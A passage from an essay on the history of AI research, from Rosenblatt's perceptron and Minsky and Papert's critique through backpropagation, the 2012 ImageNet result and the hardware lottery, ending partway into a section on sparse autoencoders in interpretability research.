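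Rosenblatt's convergence theorem of 1960 guarantees that if some set of weights classifies all the patterns correctly, the perceptron learning rule will find such a set after a finite number of corrections. Marvin Minsky of MIT, who became the perceptron's best-known critic, said he did not believe the theorem at first and later admired Rosenblatt for guessing it. But the theorem can't be used to predict how long training will take or whether suitable weights exist.

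In 1958, Rosenblatt demonstrated a perceptron simulated on a computer. It learned to tell whether a square was on the left or right of its field of view, and was correct in 97 of 100 trials. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy, which paid for the work, expected such machines to walk, talk and be conscious of their existence. The perceptron grouped patterns by how much they overlapped, not by their shape. Olazaran points out that it could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size if both had appeared at random on either side. Rosenblatt repeatedly acknowledged this limitation in print.

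### Exclusive-or

The simplest task that defeats a single layer of adjustable weights is exclusive-or, in which a unit should fire when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The weights and threshold would have to meet four conditions:

- With both inputs off, the sum is 0, so 0 < θ.
- With only the first on, w₁ ≥ θ.
- With only the second on, w₂ ≥ θ.
- With both on, w₁ + w₂ < θ.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, w₁ + w₂ must be greater than θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so no amount of training can find them.

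An intermediate unit solves the problem. It has a weight of 1 from each input and a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both inputs are on. The output unit has a weight of 1 from each input, a weight of −2 from the intermediate unit, and a threshold of 0.5. When one input is on, the output unit receives 1 and fires. When both are on, it receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and does not fire.

All of this was known before 1969. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks. He also wrote that networks with more layers could compute any logical function, but that nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate layers.

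### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. Their results go well beyond exclusive-or, which a perceptron can compute if one of its association units is wired like the intermediate unit above. They asked how many sensors an association unit must be connected to for the perceptron to do a given task. If a unit must be connected to every sensor, the perceptron loses its supposed advantage of combining simple local observations.

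To compute parity, which is whether the number of active sensors is odd or even, a perceptron needs at least one association unit connected to every sensor. Parity depends only on how many sensors are active, not on which ones, so if any set of weights computes it, the average of that set over all rearrangements of the sensors does too. After averaging, the sum that reaches the response unit is a polynomial in the number of active sensors, and its degree is at most k, the largest number of sensors connected to any one association unit. If there are N sensors, this polynomial must cross the threshold N times, once for each step as the number of active sensors goes from 0 to N. A polynomial of degree k can cross a given level at most k times, so k must be at least N. The Mark 1 had 400 sensors and allowed each association unit at most 40 connections, so it could not have computed parity over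 its whole field of view.

Minsky and Papert also studied connectedness, the task of telling whether a figure is all in one piece. One of their proofs concerns perceptrons whose association units each take input from only a small area. They drew four long figures that differ only at their two ends. The first is in two pieces. Changing either end alone joins the pieces, but changing both leaves the figure in two pieces again. No association unit covers both ends, so changing one end adds the same amount to the perceptron's weighted sum whatever is at the other end. As with exclusive-or, if each change alone raises the sum enough for the perceptron to output "connected", both together must do so as well, and that output is wrong.

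They added that short programs for an ordinary computer could do both tasks. That comparison was less damaging than it looked, because a programmer who already knew how to do the tasks had written the programs, while the perceptron was supposed to learn them.

### A theorem and a guess

The theorems apply to perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights. For networks with more layers, Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem, and allowed that someone might find a powerful learning theorem for such networks. Yuxi Liu, who has written a guide to the book's mathematics, notes that most of the book's interpretation is in the last chapter. The judgement appears there, after twelve chapters of exact results.

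The theorems proved that a single-layer perceptron cannot recognize every pattern. But they would be true whether or not anyone could train a network with several layers, so their likelihood ratio on that question is 1. A reader who became more pessimistic about multilayer networks after reading the book was relying on its authors' judgement rather than their proofs.

Neural network researchers read the theorems differently. David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, reviewed the book in 1970 and complained that it treated a first step as the final structure. He also argued that people can't perceive parity either, since nobody can see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots. People also can't easily tell which of the two spirals on the book's cover is connected. Bernard Widrow, who led a neural network group at Stanford University, thought the book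 had defined perceptrons so narrowly that its results were irrelevant to his more complicated machines.

Block was right about parity, but he dismissed connectedness too quickly. People easily see that a cup and the table behind it are separate objects, and Rosenblatt had listed separating a figure from its background among the most baffling problems he faced.

### Why two groups had already left

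By 1969, two of the three main American neural network groups had moved to other work. Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff had published their own learning rule in 1960, which adjusts the weights in proportion to the error, but it worked only for one layer. Widrow's group had a procedure that seemed to train small networks with two adjustable layers, but they could not find a general rule. Widrow told Olazaran, roughly, that they had tried repeatedly and never succeeded, and he thought this was why he had stopped. The one-layer rule worked very well in adaptive antennas, and others later used it in modems and to cancel echoes on telephone lines.

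Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) built the largest of the early machines, Minos, which had 6,600 adjustable weights. In one test it had to learn 75 map symbols of 15 kinds. After 75 passes through the same 75 symbols, it was still making about five errors per pass when a projector fault ended the test. This group could not train a second layer either. Its money was running out by 1966, and it hired one of Minsky's former students, who taught its members LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. The group then built Shakey, a mobile robot that used symbolic descriptions to plan its way around a room of large blocks.

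The book came too late to drive these groups away, but its arguments may still have had an effect, because Minsky had been making many of the same points at conferences since the late 1950s and published some of them in 1961. He also consulted for the SRI group. Still, the people who left mostly gave their own lack of progress as the reason, and Rosenblatt's 1962 book had already listed training earlier layers as an unsolved problem.

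### Who had the money and the computers

Minsky and Papert wanted to influence funding. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers had been trying to get money for bigger machines that did not seem to be leading anywhere. In 1988, Papert recalled "some hostility in the energy behind the research" and said that misleading practical projects had been using up money and effort.

The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) provided about 75 per cent of American AI funding for ten years from 1964, according to figures from the sociologist James Fleck cited by Olazaran. ARPA concentrated its support on a few centres, chiefly MIT, Carnegie and Stanford, which could therefore afford large computers. The SRI group did not get a computer for simulations until June 1964, four years after its main project began.

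Rosenblatt relied mainly on the Office of Naval Research. Marvin Denicoff, who worked there, remembered that it typically had $40,000 or $50,000 to give, while ARPA could provide hundreds of thousands or even millions. Denicoff said that Rosenblatt never attracted that much because he did not promise a large practical payoff. A colleague at Cornell said in 1971 that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until recently. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless the colleague's figure includes money from other agencies or for other projects, such as Rosenblatt's experiments on memory in rats. Both men agreed that he later had too little money. American science funding had also begun to grow more slowly around 1965, and military agencies increasingly wanted practical results.

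Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons until he died in a sailing accident in 1971. His last one, Tobermory, was supposed to see, hear and speak.

### The official history

Many later accounts said that researchers abandoned neural networks because Minsky and Papert had proved that the networks could not progress. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) calls this the official history and argues that it took hold because symbolic AI was becoming established and its proponents needed to justify its position. Papert also found the story unsatisfactory, and wrote in *One AI or Many?* that it gave him a role in a romance with echoes of a fairy tale.

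Symbolic AI researchers had begun to dismiss neural networks well before the proofs appeared. In 1963, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman edited *Computers and Thought*, the most important early collection of papers on AI. They left out neural networks, explaining that symbolic programs had made "tangible progress" while progress with networks was "barely discernible". Kuhn complained that textbooks make past disputes disappear. This book omitted a dispute that was still going on, so students who learned AI from it would have had little reason to look at neural networks.

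Olazaran gives strong evidence that the theorems' reputation differed from what they proved, but his explanation of why the dispute ended is weaker. Following some sociologists, he assumes that scientists can always interpret results in more than one way, and that technical superiority therefore cannot explain why a controversy ends. His own interviews fit this assumption badly, because Widrow and the SRI researchers told him that they could not make multilayer networks learn, which is a technical reason. The interviews also took place around 1989, when neural networks were popular again, so people may have remembered their earlier doubts about the networks, or about the networks' critics, somewhat differently.

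### Was leaving reasonable?

Leaving neural networks was probably reasonable for most of the people involved, because they had no method for training the networks they needed and their other work was succeeding. Their hardware was also poor. The Mark 1 filled a room and stored its weights in motor-driven electrical controls, which Rosenblatt called an intolerable solution for very large systems. Marshall Yovits, who had funded him at the Office of Naval Research, thought a larger machine would have been pointless even if there had been money for one. Denicoff said that researchers in every declining field ask for one more year and another million dollars.

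But years of failure were only modest evidence that no training method existed. Suppose, with invented figures, that three groups would fail with 95 per cent probability if there were no practical method, and with 60 per cent probability if there were one that was hard to find. The likelihood ratio in favour of there being no practical method is then 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. That might be enough reason for a researcher with better prospects elsewhere to leave, but not for everyone to abandon the field. Backpropagation, which later made it practical to train several layers, generalizes Widrow and Hoff's rule.

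Poor hardware was also a stronger reason not to build large machines than not to look for a learning rule, which a few people could have done on small grants. This episode resembles Zollman's model of premature abandonment more than the ulcer case does, because researchers had worked on the better option before dropping it. But they dropped it mostly because of their own failures, and no single misleading result had to spread among them.

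### Small problems and large claims

In the early 1960s, symbolic AI had more impressive evidence than neural networks did. Its programs proved theorems, solved puzzles and played passable checkers. Newell and Simon later stated the theory behind this work as the hypothesis that a system that manipulates symbols has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". The programs were good evidence that symbol manipulation could solve some problems that seem to require thought, but much weaker evidence that it could solve problems in general.

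The main reason is that search becomes harder very quickly as problems grow. If a program has 10 options at each step, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five steps and 10¹⁵ sequences of fifteen. A heuristic that leaves only three options at each step reduces these numbers to 243 and about 14 million, but there are still about 200 trillion sequences of thirty steps. A method that will fail on realistic problems can therefore do very well on small ones, so success on small problems is little evidence that a method will work on realistic ones.

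Each school judged progress by the problems it handled best. Symbolic AI researchers chose the problems for their programs and also supplied much of what the programs needed to solve them. Minsky wrote in 1968 that symbolic programs solved harder problems than neural networks because they started with suitable methods and specific facts. He added that the field had agreed to set aside the question of how a program could acquire such knowledge. This was a sensible way to divide the work, but it set aside learning, which the perceptron was built to do. In 1973 the main AI conference decided not to accept papers on pattern recognition, the task at which neural networks seemed most promising.

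### Dreyfus and Lighthill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized AI researchers for treating small successes as evidence that larger ones would follow, first in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, and again in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that work on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had succeeded early on simple tasks and then run into unexpected difficulty. When Feigenbaum and Feldman claimed tangible progress, he replied that the first man to climb a tree could have claimed tangible progress toward reaching the moon. Simon and Newell had predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no program was close to achieving this.

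Dreyfus also argued that people do not think by following explicit rules. A chess player notices a promising part of the board before working out any moves, and someone in conversation usually grasps which meaning of a word is meant without considering the others. This was a reasonable objection to symbolic programs as models of the mind, but a machine might get the same results in a different way. In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion, largely by searching enormous numbers of positions. Dreyfus's point about the tree was the better argument because it did not depend on how people think.

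In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review the field, partly because of quarrels within the AI department at Edinburgh. He divided the research into advanced automation (A), computer studies of the brain and nervous system (C), and work on general-purpose robots and problem solvers (B), which was meant to connect the other two. The *Lighthill report* of 1973 judged category B a failure. It called the attempt to build a robot with hand-eye coordination and common sense entirely disappointing, and said that chess programs played no better than amateurs. Lighthill's main objection was that search grew explosively, which soon made general methods too slow. Programs worked only when people gave them heuristics specific to the problem.

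John McCarthy, who created LISP, answered Lighthill in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He noted that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and had named many authors without citing any specific papers. Lighthill had himself described his report, *Artificial Intelligence*, as a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion.

His inexperience matters more for his forecasts than for his point about search, which anyone could check. He expected that within 25 years automation would become ordinary engineering, brain modelling would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon category B. He had good evidence that existing methods did not scale, but little about methods that nobody had yet invented. His forecasts therefore went beyond his evidence, much as Minsky and Papert's judgment about multilayer networks had.

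British support for AI fell sharply after the Lighthill report, and American agencies cut robotics funding during the 1970s, including ARPA's support for the robot Shakey. Symbolic AI still kept its main laboratories and its place in the textbooks. Only a few researchers, such as Stephen Grossberg, continued to work on neural networks.

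## The return of neural networks, 1980 to 2026

In 1980, few American AI researchers still worked on neural networks. By late 2026, neural networks were the basis of nearly all leading AI systems. In the 1980s, researchers learned how to train networks with several layers, but most people in the field did not change their minds until 2012, when such networks beat the established methods of image and speech recognition by wide margins.

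### The trouble with expert systems

The main commercial product of symbolic AI in the 1980s was the expert system, a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to check that each computer it sold came with the right cables, boards and cabinets, and thought it saved millions of dollars a year. But the company kept changing its products, so programmers had to revise roughly half of XCON's thousands of rules every year. A new rule can also change how an old one works, and the number of pairs of rules grows from 4,950 with a hundred rules to about 50 million with ten thousand. Most pairs never interact, but a programmer may not know which ones do.

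Expert systems also failed when a case fell outside their rules. Douglas Lenat, a symbolic AI researcher, liked to tell the story of a medical program that diagnosed a rusty car with measles because it had no rule that cars don't get measles. Holloway's *The Second AI Winter (1987–1993)* attributes such failures to the qualification problem, which is that nobody can list every condition a rule depends on. For example, the rule that birds fly needs exceptions for penguins, birds with broken wings, and endless other cases.

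AI lost much of its funding at the end of the 1980s. The market for Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run symbolic programs, collapsed in 1987 because ordinary desktop computers had become cheaper and more powerful. *AI winter* reports that the Strategic Computing Initiative, a large American military programme, cancelled new spending on AI in 1988, and that by 1993 companies were reluctant to install and maintain new expert systems.

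The collapse of the Lisp machine was poor evidence against symbolic AI, since the same programs could run on desktop computers. The Computer History Museum's *AI*, a record of a 2018 meeting of expert-system pioneers, gives several business reasons for the industry's decline, including poor management and a lack of standards. It also mentions the complexity of the systems and describes how other products absorbed some of the technology. The pioneers had an interest in blaming business rather than the technology. The cost of maintenance is stronger evidence against symbolic AI, because it was a problem even for XCON, which worked. None of this was evidence that neural networks would do better.

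### What backpropagation solved

Rosenblatt's rule could train only the last layer of a network, because the researcher knows the correct output only for units in that layer. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, which also trains the earlier, or hidden, layers. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates backpropagation's invention to 1963 and a reinvention to 1976.

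Backpropagation calculates how much the final error would change if a hidden unit's output changed slightly. This requires units that respond smoothly. The perceptron's units jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold, so a small change in a weight usually doesn't change the output. A common replacement is the logistic function, which turns a unit's total input x into an output between 0 and 1, given by y = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The slope of this curve is y(1 − y).

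Take a chain of one input x, one hidden unit with output h, and one output unit with output o. The weight w₁ leads into the hidden unit and w₂ leads from it to the output unit. If the correct answer is t, the error signals for the two units are

δ₂ = (t − o) × o(1 − o)

δ₁ = δ₂ × w₂ × h(1 − h).

Each weight then changes in proportion to its input times the signal of the unit it leads into, so Δw₂ = ηδ₂h and Δw₁ = ηδ₁x. Suppose x is 1, w₁ is 0, w₂ is 2 and t is 1. Then h is 0.5 and o is about 0.73. The output unit's signal is 0.27 × 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.053, and the hidden unit's is 0.053 × 2 × 0.25, or about 0.026, so both weights rise. If a hidden unit leads to several units, its signal is the sum of their contributions.

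A network trained this way can learn exclusive-or by forming the kind of intermediate unit that someone previously had to wire by hand. This refuted Minsky and Papert's guess that adding layers would be sterile. But training no longer had a convergence theorem, and it can stop at poor weights that no small change improves.

In deep networks, which have many hidden layers, the error signal also faded before it reached the first layers. The factor h(1 − h) is never more than 1/4, so if the weights are close to 1, the signal shrinks at least fourfold with each layer it passes back through. After five layers it is less than a thousandth of its original size, and the first layers hardly learn.

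### Why the field did not convert

Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) recall that around 1990, neural networks with one hidden layer had some success in speech recognition, but improved too little on the established method to replace it. Neither the computers nor the training methods of the time could handle many layers and large amounts of data. So engineers kept their existing systems and used networks mainly to supply extra features.

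Computer vision also had too little data. Caltech 101, one of the first standard sets of labelled images, appeared in 2004, and researchers commonly trained on 15 to 30 images in each of its 101 classes. A network with millions of weights can memorize accidental details of 3,000 images. Hooker adds that software was a problem, because LISP and Prolog, the languages AI students had to learn, suited logic but were cumbersome for networks.

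Olazaran, who finished his history in 1991, considered the old controversy reopened, which seems fair. Backpropagation had shown that multilayer networks could learn, but researchers who already had a working method wanted to know whether networks learned better. For about twenty years, networks were usually not much better.

### ImageNet in 2012

The ImageNet challenge was an annual competition in recognizing objects in photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organizers collected photographs from Flickr and search engines and paid people online to check what each one showed. The 2012 contest had 1,000 categories, 120 of them dog breeds, and 1,281,167 training images. An earlier competition, PASCAL VOC, had 20 categories and about 20,000 images.

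Each test image had one correct label. A program could make five guesses per image, and its error rate was the share of images for which all five were wrong. The organizers collected new images for the test and released 100,000 of them without labels. Entrants sent in their guesses and learned their scores when the competition closed. The organizers later checked 1,500 test labels and found five mistakes.

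Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, of the University of Toronto, entered a network now called AlexNet, which had 60 million weights in eight layers. Five were convolutional, which means they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so a pattern learned in one corner can be recognized in another. The team used dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. They trained it for about a week on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for video games.

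AlexNet got 16.4 per cent of the test images wrong (16,422), and the runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, got 26.2 per cent wrong (26,172). A second entry from Toronto, trained on extra images, had an error rate of 15.3 per cent. The random choice of test images would typically change the gap between AlexNet and the runner-up by less than 0.2 percentage points, so luck does not explain a gap of almost ten. AlexNet also beat the runner-up in nearly every category.

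The Tokyo team and the teams close behind it used hand-designed features, such as the directions of edges in small patches, and trained only a simple classifier on top of them. These methods had almost stopped improving. The 2011 winner also used them and had an error rate of 25.8 per cent, though on a slightly different set of categories.

| Year | Winning entry | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC (hand-designed features) | 28.2 |
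| 2011 | XRCE (hand-designed features) | 25.8 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57 |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25 |

Every winner from 2012 on used a deep convolutional network. In 2013 there were 24 teams, more than the 21 of the previous three years combined, and Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority used such networks. In 2014 almost all of the 36 teams did. Most entrants changed their method within a year, whereas geneticists and geologists had taken five to ten years to agree on their theories.

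### Speech recognition

By the time of the ImageNet result, speech researchers had reached a similar conclusion. Hinton and colleagues wrote a paper on behalf of research groups at the University of Toronto and three commercial rivals, Microsoft, Google and IBM. Speech systems of the time divided words into short pieces of sound and used a statistical model, the Gaussian mixture, to measure how well each piece matched a moment of the recording. The four groups replaced this model with a deep network and kept most of the rest of the system.

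| Task | Hours of training speech | Error with deep network (%) | Error with Gaussian mixture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard (telephone calls) | 309 | 18.5 | 27.4 |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 17.5 | 18.8 |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 30.4 | 36.2 |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 | 12.3 | 16.0 |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 47.6 | 52.3 |

The error rates are percentages of words, except for Bing, where they are percentages of sentences. Google's older system made more errors than its neural network, despite being trained on far more data. On Switchboard, the Gaussian mixture needed 2,000 hours of speech and several extra processing steps to match the error rate of the network trained on 309 hours.

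The Switchboard experiments also tested the effect of depth. A network with one hidden layer and 45 million weights had an error rate of 25.7 per cent. A network with seven hidden layers, the same number of weights and the same stretch of sound as input had an error rate of 19.6 per cent. This comparison came much closer to isolating the effect of depth than AlexNet's victory did, because AlexNet differed from its competitors in several ways at once.

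The four groups were not fully independent, since they were writing about their own successes and Hinton was an author of both this paper and AlexNet. However, the companies had spent years tuning the systems that neural networks outperformed.

### Why people believed it

Neural network researchers had announced impressive results before, but Rosenblatt had chosen the task for his 1958 demonstration himself. The ImageNet organizers had designed their test before anyone knew which method would win, and entrants who used hand-designed features had accepted it by competing. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) also reported an error below 19 per cent on the 2010 test images, compared with 28.2 per cent for that year's winner, but this was weaker evidence because the organizers had made the 2010 labels public.

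A laboratory that doubted the result could replicate it with the free training images, two GPUs and about a week, so by the next competition many groups had trained such networks themselves. Their success was evidence that AlexNet had not won only because Krizhevsky was an unusually good programmer. The method also worked on other problems. In the object detection contest, where a program must also locate each object, the best score almost doubled between 2013 and 2014 as entrants adopted deep networks.

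Both sides here had agreed in advance on a measure of technical superiority, and one side then did much better on it. This counts against Olazaran's claim that technical superiority cannot end a controversy. But the measure was still a choice, and people who cared about something other than labelling photographs had no reason to be persuaded by the result.

*Academic competitions* (2023) sensibly calls the challenge a catalyst and test bed for deep learning rather than the source of its ideas. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) emphasizes the arrival of huge amounts of data and computing power. Both accounts are compatible with the evidence having been decisive. Data and GPUs made it possible for networks to win in 2012, and because the test was hidden, everyone knew that they had won.

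### What the scores left open

The 2012 results were strong evidence that features a network learns work better than features people design. They did not show that symbolic AI was wrong, because no leading competitor was symbolic. The runner-up on ImageNet and the Gaussian mixtures used in speech recognition also learned from examples. The results therefore provided almost no evidence either way about whether a machine needs explicit rules to reason.

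A low error rate also did not show that a network recognized things as people do. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make AlexNet mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and the accuracy of existing networks fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The better networks mostly remained better, so the progress was real, but the original scores had overstated how accurate the networks would be on new photographs.

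*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) says that a trained human has an error rate of about 5 per cent on the ImageNet task, and that people sometimes called ResNet's 3.57 per cent "super-human". The human figure comes from one person who had practised on 500 images. A second person, with less practice, had an error rate of 12 per cent. Both had to tell apart 120 breeds of dog, which is an unusual task for a person and a poor measure of how well people see.

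### The hardware lottery

Hooker thinks that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. She calls this the hardware lottery, and neural networks are her main example of an idea that lost it for decades. Ordinary processors carry out instructions one after another and spend much of their time moving data to and from memory. Training a network is largely matrix multiplication, which consists of many simple calculations that can be done at the same time. GPUs do this well because video games need it too. Hooker says that researchers at Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores in 2012 for a task that others did a year later with two cores and four GPUs.

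She worries that networks now have the advantage that symbolic AI used to have. Chip makers design for matrix multiplication because they know those chips will sell, and a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop. An idea that needs a different kind of calculation will look bad even if it is good. Her example is capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to keep track of how an object's parts fit together. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs.

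One reply is that a method is better if it suits the available hardware. An engineer who needed software to read handwriting in 1995 had no GPU cluster to run it on. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, argued in 2019 that the methods that won over the previous seventy years were those that kept improving as computing became cheaper. If so, a method is good partly because it can use more computing. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) partly agrees, noting that the lottery can speed up progress by concentrating effort on what works now, but warns that researchers may lock in what is merely convenient. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence which chips companies build, for instance by writing algorithms for hardware that isn't yet widely available.

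The reply is a good defence of people who use what works, but it does less to show that the winning idea is the best one, which Hooker doubts. A field could reasonably put most of its effort into networks that suit GPUs and still be wrong to conclude that the alternatives had failed. Palmer's stain is a fair comparison, because a test on unsuitable equipment will come out negative even if the idea is good.

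But Hooker blames hardware too much for the long delay. Hinton and colleagues blame training methods as well, and large labelled datasets like ImageNet did not exist in 1990. She also admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, so her thesis is difficult to test. Her forecast has held up less well than her history. In 2020 she thought larger networks were bringing diminishing returns, and compared the effort to building a ladder to the moon, much as Dreyfus had compared early AI to climbing a tree to get there. Networks trained with far more computing have since done many things that the networks of 2020 could not.

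### Where the approach stands in 2026

Some of these achievements are on tests designed to be hard for neural networks. In 2019, François Chollet published ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a new rule from a few examples. GPT-3, a large language model (a network trained to predict the next piece of a text), scored zero. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored about 76 per cent. Chollet and his colleagues have since released harder versions, and models have improved quickly on those too.

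As with AlexNet, outsiders designed the test for such results and kept part of it hidden. But almost nobody can repeat the training, because a leading model takes far more than AlexNet's two GPUs and a week, and companies rarely publish enough detail for anyone to try.

In mathematics, some researchers have combined networks with symbolic programs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a conventional program can check every step. In 2024 AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal, though some problems took them up to three days and people had translated the problems into formal language. AlphaProof searches for proofs, as the Logic Theorist did in 1956, but it learned its heuristics from practice instead of having them programmed in. The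 checker also deals with the reliability problem within its own domain, because it rejects any wrong proof the network produces. People still have to check that the formal statement means what the original problem meant.

In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs written in ordinary language, without using a formal proof checker. Solving these problems therefore did not require explicit formal rules, although human experts had to check the proofs.

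Yann LeCun trained convolutional networks with backpropagation in 1989 and shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He still doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is that they produce text piece by piece, so mistakes accumulate. If each piece has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n pieces is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which is 37 per cent when e is 1 per cent and n is 100. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one. Models that reread and correct their own work do recover, and the long proofs of 2025 are good evidence against the simple form of this argument.

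His other argument is that text contains too little about how the physical world behaves. He wants networks to learn from video by predicting what will happen next in abstract terms, without predicting every pixel. At the end of 2025 he left Meta to found a company that builds such "world models". Success in mathematics is barely relevant to this argument, since mathematicians write down most of what matters. To persuade people who work on language models, he would probably need a result like AlexNet's, with a world model beating language models by a wide margin on a physical task that somebody else had chosen.

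## Sparse autoencoders in AI interpretability, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2025, much of the research on how language models work internally came to rely on one tool, the sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret. In 2025, several groups compared it with much simpler methods on practical tasks. The simpler methods usually performed better, and one of the leading teams turned to other work. This was a small, fast case of convergence on a method within alignment research.

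### Neurons with several meanings

Researchers call this kind of work mechanistic interpretability. A language model represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer changes. Early researchers examined single neurons, each of which contributes one number, and found some that tracked quotation marks or brackets. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. When one fires, an observer can't tell which of those things is present.

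The superposition hypothesis explains why one neuron can respond to unrelated features by supposing that a model stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the text, such as being in Arabic, that corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Two neurons can store three features if each feature has its own direction. For example, (1, 0) could stand for dogs, (0, 1) for law and (0.6, 0.8) for Arabic. The first neuron would respond to dogs and Arabic, and the second to law and Arabic. The features interfere little with one another as long as few are active at once.

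In 2022, researchers at Anthropic showed that very small networks store features in superposition. It is less certain that large language models do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, still calls superposition a hypothesis, because neurons can become polysemantic even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

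An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Here the input, x, is the list of activations for one word. An encoder turns x into a longer list, z, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the weights W₁ and W₂ and the biases b₁ and b₂. Each number in z is a latent. Each latent has a direction, which is a column of W₂, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to the latents' values. A standard loss, which training tries to make small, is

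L = |x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, scaled by λ, that pushes most latents to zero for any given word.

Suppose the autoencoder has learned the three directions above, its biases are zero, and x is (1.2, 1.6). Two codes reproduce x exactly. One sets dogs to 1.2 and law to 1.6, and the other sets Arabic to 2. If λ is 0.4, the dogs-and-law code has a loss of 0.4 × 2.8 = 1.12 and the Arabic code has a loss of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so training favours the Arabic code. That code is right if the text is in Arabic but wrong if the text is about a lawsuit over a dog, and its loss is 0.8 in both cases, so the loss can't be used to detect the mistake.

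The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate every feature, which researchers call shrinkage. If the Arabic latent falls from 2 to 1.8, the error rises from 0 to 0.2² = 0.04, but the penalty falls from 0.8 to 0.72, so the total loss falls from 0.8 to 0.76. A top-k autoencoder avoids shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest latents. If each latent's initial value is how far x extends along its direction, the three values here are 1.2, 1.6 and 2. With k = 1, only the 2 remains, and the reconstruction is exact.

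### Why researchers took it up

The idea behind sparse autoencoders came from neuroscience. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field broke natural images down into sparse combinations of simple patterns, which resembled the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to. In 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, and separately Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, applied the approach to small language models. Many of the latents had meanings that a person could state in a few words, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers, while the models' neurons mostly did not.

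In 2024, Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and extracted millions of features. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held it at a high value, the chatbot brought up the bridge in its answers to unrelated questions. This was good evidence that the feature influenced what the model wrote and was not just correlated with it. But the demonstration did not require sparse autoencoders to outperform other methods, so it was not evidence that they were the best way to find or use such a feature.

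Other groups then made it easy to join in. Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a large set of trained autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, and another group published Llama Scope for one of Meta's models. Training autoencoders is expensive, so free ones helped newcomers much as free fly stocks had helped geneticists. Anyone could also look up latents on the website Neuronpedia. In a 2024 update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them.

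Many researchers hoped to list every concept inside a model and check the list for anything dangerous. They also had a steady supply of puzzles whose solutions they could recognize. For instance, they addressed shrinkage with gated autoencoders, which compute whether a latent is active separately from how active it is, and with JumpReLU autoencoders, which learn a threshold for each latent. This work was normal science in Kuhn's sense, and it was productive by its own standards.

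### What the field measured

Nobody knew which concepts a language model uses, so researchers could not directly check whether an autoencoder had found the right ones. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) say in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that earlier researchers had mostly evaluated autoencoders with indirect measures such as reconstruction error. Researchers also measured how much worse the language model predicted text when they replaced its activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction.

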